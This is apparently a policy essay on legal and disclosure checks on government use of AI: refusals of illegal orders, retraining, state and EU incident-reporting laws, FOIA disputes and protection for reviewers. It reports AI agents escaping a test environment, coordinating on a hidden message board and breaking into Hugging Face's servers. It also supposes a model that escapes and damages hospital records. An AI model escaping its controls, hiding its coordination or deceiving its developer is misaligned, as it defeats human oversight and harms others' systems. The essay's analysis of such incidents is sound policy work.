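American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. That standard would suit military AI fairly well. An AI that followed it would refuse an order like the one to drag South Korean lawmakers out of their chamber, but would leave arguable cases for people to judge.

Having AI refuse plainly illegal orders works less well if the government decides which orders are plainly illegal. In February 2025 Trump ordered that the president's and attorney general's legal opinions bind all executive branch employees in their official work. If AI agents had to follow the same rule, a president could make them accept an illegal order by having the attorney general call it legal. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved interrogation methods, including waterboarding, that many other lawyers considered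 torture.

Courts would be a more independent authority, but a coup can be over in hours, before they could rule. The AI could follow any existing court order and refuse a short list of acts that Congress had defined in advance. The list could include using force against the legislature, altering a vote count or removing judges from a courthouse. A president's lawyers would find it harder to argue around such specific bans.

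### Who can retrain the model?

Anyone with the weights and enough technical skill can train a model to stop refusing. Claude's constitution also tells it not to resist retraining, because an AI that resisted its developers could be dangerous if its values were wrong. Built-in refusal can therefore stop a colonel or a minister who only uses the model, but it offers little protection against whoever controls the model's training. The constitution may not cover the models the military uses, since Anthropic applies it to its general-access models and says some specialized models don't fully fit it.

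A government without the weights could try to order a company to do the retraining. In the United States it could use the Defense Production Act, but federal rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Officials could argue that Claude without two contract clauses is still the same product, but it would be harder to argue this about Claude after Anthropic had retrained it to obey. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts did not have to settle this question.

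Such an order would also raise a First Amendment question, because the government generally can't force people to express views they reject. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't exchange ideas by reading billions of model weights, so the ruling may not protect them. Anthropic could argue that it expresses its values through its choices in training. The government could answer that it is buying a tool and has no interest in the company's opinions. In 2025, early in a case, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to treat even a chatbot's words as speech.

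### How the appeals ruling affects built-in limits

The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's training on a constitution among the restrictions Anthropic places on the model. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for models the military already uses. The majority answered that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

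This worry is reasonable, because a developer that can train a model to refuse to help with a coup can also train it to help with one. But the same reasoning applies to every AI developer, and it gives a defense secretary grounds to exclude any company that trains its models to refuse orders.

The ruling does not forbid such training, and a model that refused only illegal orders would be compatible with "all lawful uses". But the Pentagon would have to trust the developer's judgment of what is illegal, and it could cite a lack of trust as a reason to choose a more obedient model.

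Congress could fix much of this by writing the list of forbidden acts into law and requiring every supplier's military AI to refuse them. Independent testers would check each new version, with access to its weights and training data so they could also look for hidden loyalties. The limits would then come from elected lawmakers, and a secretary could not avoid them by changing suppliers. Congress could also amend the 2018 law so that "manipulate" covered only hostile or deceptive acts. Trump would be unlikely to sign either change on its own, so supporters would probably have to put them in the defense bill.

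## What would transparency requirements have to reveal?

Congress could ban officials from using AI against their political opponents, but the ban would do little if nobody outside the government could tell when officials broke it. Some American states now require AI developers to report serious accidents and publish part of what they know about their models' dangers. Federal officials can hold back a model and use it themselves, but they have disclosed very little about how they do either.

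### When only officials know

Disclosure can make a government more powerful if nobody else receives the information. For example, if an AI company tells a minister in confidence that one of its models escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's records, the minister can offer to keep quiet in return for a favor, such as early use of the next model. Telling the public too would remove that leverage and let customers and legislators judge the company for themselves.

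American developers already give the White House sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials chose early users from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Those customer lists could also show a president which banks and manufacturers rely on a company that has fallen out of favor. There is no evidence that anyone has used them that way.

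Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the federal testing center, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put Trump's executive order into effect. A short pause is defensible when agencies are dividing up new duties. But testing could continue during the pause, so officials could keep learning what the models can do without telling the public.

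### What developers must tell the states and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are now very similar. Both require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more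 than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new models, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training needed for a model to count | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
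| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Not required every year, but regulators can evaluate a model themselves |

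The figure for California's fine comes from BillTrack50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the New York legislature originally passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, which the amendments cut to $1 million and $3 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The European Union could fine the same company $300 million. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than either state's fine, but only if the public finds out about the violation.

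Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. New York's lawmakers considered outside audits and whistleblower protections but left both out of the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

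Audits are valuable here because developers write their own safety frameworks, and the laws give them a reason to promise less. A promise to "monitor models appropriately" is much harder to break than a promise to read every suspicious transcript within a day. An auditor could at least establish whether the company kept its promises, and point out any that were too vague to check.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

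In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own investigation, which OpenAI had invited. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

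This disclosure was unusually open, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Axios reports that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Both California and New York define a "critical safety incident" mainly by its harm, so an incident usually counts only if somebody is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. There is an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The secret message board might qualify, but a developer's lawyers could argue that an attack on one company's servers falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

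A better definition would include every escape from a test environment and every break-in to someone else's computers, whatever the damage. The European code comes closer, because its reporting deadlines cover serious cybersecurity breaches as well as deaths and injuries.

An incident may stay secret even after it is reported, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From 2028, New York will publish a yearly summary that anonymizes and combines the incidents. So few companies are large enough to be covered that readers will guess which one the summary describes unless it is vague.

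A good argument for keeping some reports confidential is that companies will be more candid. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence since 1976, and the program removes their names before it publishes the reports. But the pilots send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and cannot punish anyone. AI companies could likewise report near misses to a body with no power over their releases. This would also make it harder for an official to use the reports as leverage.

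### Models that stay inside the lab

The state laws cover models that a company has not released. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change. Both states keep the summaries confidential, so the public sees little of the result.

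The public gets a report on a model only when the developer "deploys" it, which means making it available to someone outside the company. A company could therefore use a model for a year to speed up its own research without publishing anything about it. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment either. That exclusion would probably cover the federal review, so officials could have a powerful model for weeks before the public learned that it existed.

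The European rules have a similar gap. Most of them apply once a company puts a model on the market, and the law's preamble exempts some purely internal uses. But a company that plans to offer a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass the threshold. The notice gives regulators some warning, but it does not show the public what the model can do.

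### What about the government's own use?

None of these laws would expose a president who misused AI. California and New York exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and New York's law imposes duties only on nongovernmental developers. The states could not do much more. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not require a driver delivering federal mail to have a state license, and a state would have at least as much trouble inspecting the NSA's use of AI.

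Federal agencies publish an inventory of how they use AI, which had more than 1,700 entries in 2024. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to contribute, and the entries describe each system in general terms. If Anna Lorne, the invented prime minister, had to publish such an inventory, it might list her automated tax inspectors as a tool that "selects returns for audit". To learn that the tool kept selecting the opposition's donors, readers would need figures on who was audited, from someone independent who had checked the files.

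### The attempts to publish the American framework

Transparency requirements could reasonably start with the federal framework for reviewing models before release, because an administration official described it as unclassified. Companies that saw it in early August could not photograph it, so they had to rely on memory, Axios reports. One source summarized its definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials also planned a public event to promote the framework but would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

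On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, sent the administration nine questions in a U.S. Senate letter (2026). They asked which laws officials were relying on, who made the decisions, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked how the administration recorded any model changes it told a company to make, even informally. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format was a reasonable way to separate the rules from classified information, but senators in the minority could not compel the administration to follow it.

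Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the September letter. Its 28 signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needed the framework to write a law on the same subject.

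On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It wanted the rules, the participants and the criteria for choosing early users, but not the classified hacking tests or the threshold at which a model counts as covered. It sued four agencies on September 1, arguing in its complaint that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify".

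The government's first response to Protect Democracy's request was 132 pages, nearly all redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussion. The two sides then reached an agreement in the lawsuit, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government withheld everything it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports.

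Bot Mutiny describes the official list of what the government withheld:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority
- 28 messages to AI labs, 46 pages in all, naming the partners cleared to use a model before its release

Even in this refusal, the government confirmed that it had sent labs 28 messages about cleared partners between June 25 and September 17. Until then, the evidence that officials routinely approved early users had come largely from anonymous sources. These records make it harder to describe early access as the companies' own choice.

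The government withheld the records, arguing that disclosing them "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited confidential business information, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so either the official who in August called the framework unclassified was wrong, someone classified it later, or the official did not account for some classified passages. Under 2009 rules, an agency may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under the direction of a senior official.

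The claim about internal advice looks weaker for the framework than for the draft order, because officials had finished the framework and were using it. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use the exemption for internal deliberations to hide policies they have adopted. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had guided agencies for three years. Neither ruling would help Protect Democracy if a court accepted that the whole framework was properly classified. Bot Mutiny had found no decision on the government's claims by early November.

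### What outside reviewers can see

A published document may still be inaccurate, and a redacted one can mislead even when every remaining sentence is true. For example, in October 2026 METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, so it may not reach the same conclusion about more capable models.

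METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

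Both state laws allow developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, which helps later investigators. It would be more useful to let an independent reviewer read the full text immediately and publish a judgment on whether the missing material makes the company look better or worse. A reviewer can usually do this without revealing what was redacted.

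Reviews like METR's are a limited check on power because they depend largely on the developer's cooperation, which a company can withdraw after a critical review. In this review, METR also examined whether the AI might act against people's wishes, but not whether executives or officials were using an obedient model against their opponents. Reviewers with similar access could investigate that too.

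### Staff who speak to outsiders

Reviewers also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

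The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messaging about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control information about unreleased models, since a careless message could help a thief. But if employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, many will say as little as possible to a reviewer, and the company will look safer than it is.

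Existing law would do little to settle such a case. A California law protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to METR, journalists or state legislators. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which excludes lawful federal activity. An engineer who thought a company was helping the president misuse AI might therefore get no protection under this law unless the use was illegal or the company had broken the law's other rules.

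A stronger law would protect reports to Congress and to a published list of outside evaluators, who would have to keep legitimate secrets. Employees would then know in advance whom they could talk to, and companies could still fire anyone who leaked to a competitor. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal bill in 2025 that would protect AI workers who go to Congress.

People inside a government project would need protection too. American intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to Congress through the agency's head. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to complain about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. A law for AI projects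 should let the inspector general send such complaints directly to the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees.

### A minimum disclosure list

The senators, the 28 organizations and Protect Democracy asked for overlapping disclosures, and the state laws cover most of the rest. The table combines them into a minimum set of requirements and adds more detail about government use, which the state laws leave out.

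| Subject | What the public should get | What only cleared reviewers should get |
|---|---|---|
| Power to restrict models | The legal authority, the officials responsible, the deadlines and the right to appeal | Nothing |
| Tests for covered models | The abilities tested and the names of covered models on release | The questions and exact thresholds |
| Decisions to delay or restrict a model | The date, length and general reason | Evidence of a flaw until the developer fixes it |
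| Changes officials request | The fact of each request and its general purpose | Details that would help an attacker |
| Early users | The selection criteria at once, and the names when the model goes on sale | The names before then, and the customer lists |
| Government use | The agencies, purposes and legal limits, with yearly totals | Individual operations and targets |
| Strongest internal models | Their general abilities and main uses, within a few months | Full test results and monitoring records, as soon as they exist |
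| Incidents and near misses | A short account within about a month | Technical details until the danger has passed |

Yearly totals can reveal abuse without exposing an operation. In 2022 the government reported that in 2021 the FBI had searched data collected under a foreign surveillance law for Americans' information up to 3.4 million times. The total didn't identify the people whose names were searched, but it alarmed members of Congress. After the FBI tightened its rules, the number fell to about 57,000 in 2023.

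The cleared reviewers should not all work for the president, who controls most security clearances. Congress also needs its own cleared experts, even though its members do not need clearances. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could supply a permanent team, although intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. Leaders of both parties could choose additional reviewers for fixed terms.

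Those reviewers would also need the right to publish their general conclusions. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government had a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining it. The public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order for the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 Congress ended that bulk collection and required the government to release or summarize the surveillance court's most important opinions.

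Disclosure of internal models is the hardest item to get right. An announcement that an American lab has a far stronger model could alarm a foreign rival or attract thieves, so there is good reason to tell cleared reviewers first and give the public a summary later. But a delay of several months could be too long if AI is rapidly improving itself. The law could shorten the delay automatically as AI takes over more of a lab's research, and have the reviewers, rather than the lab, judge how much it has taken over.
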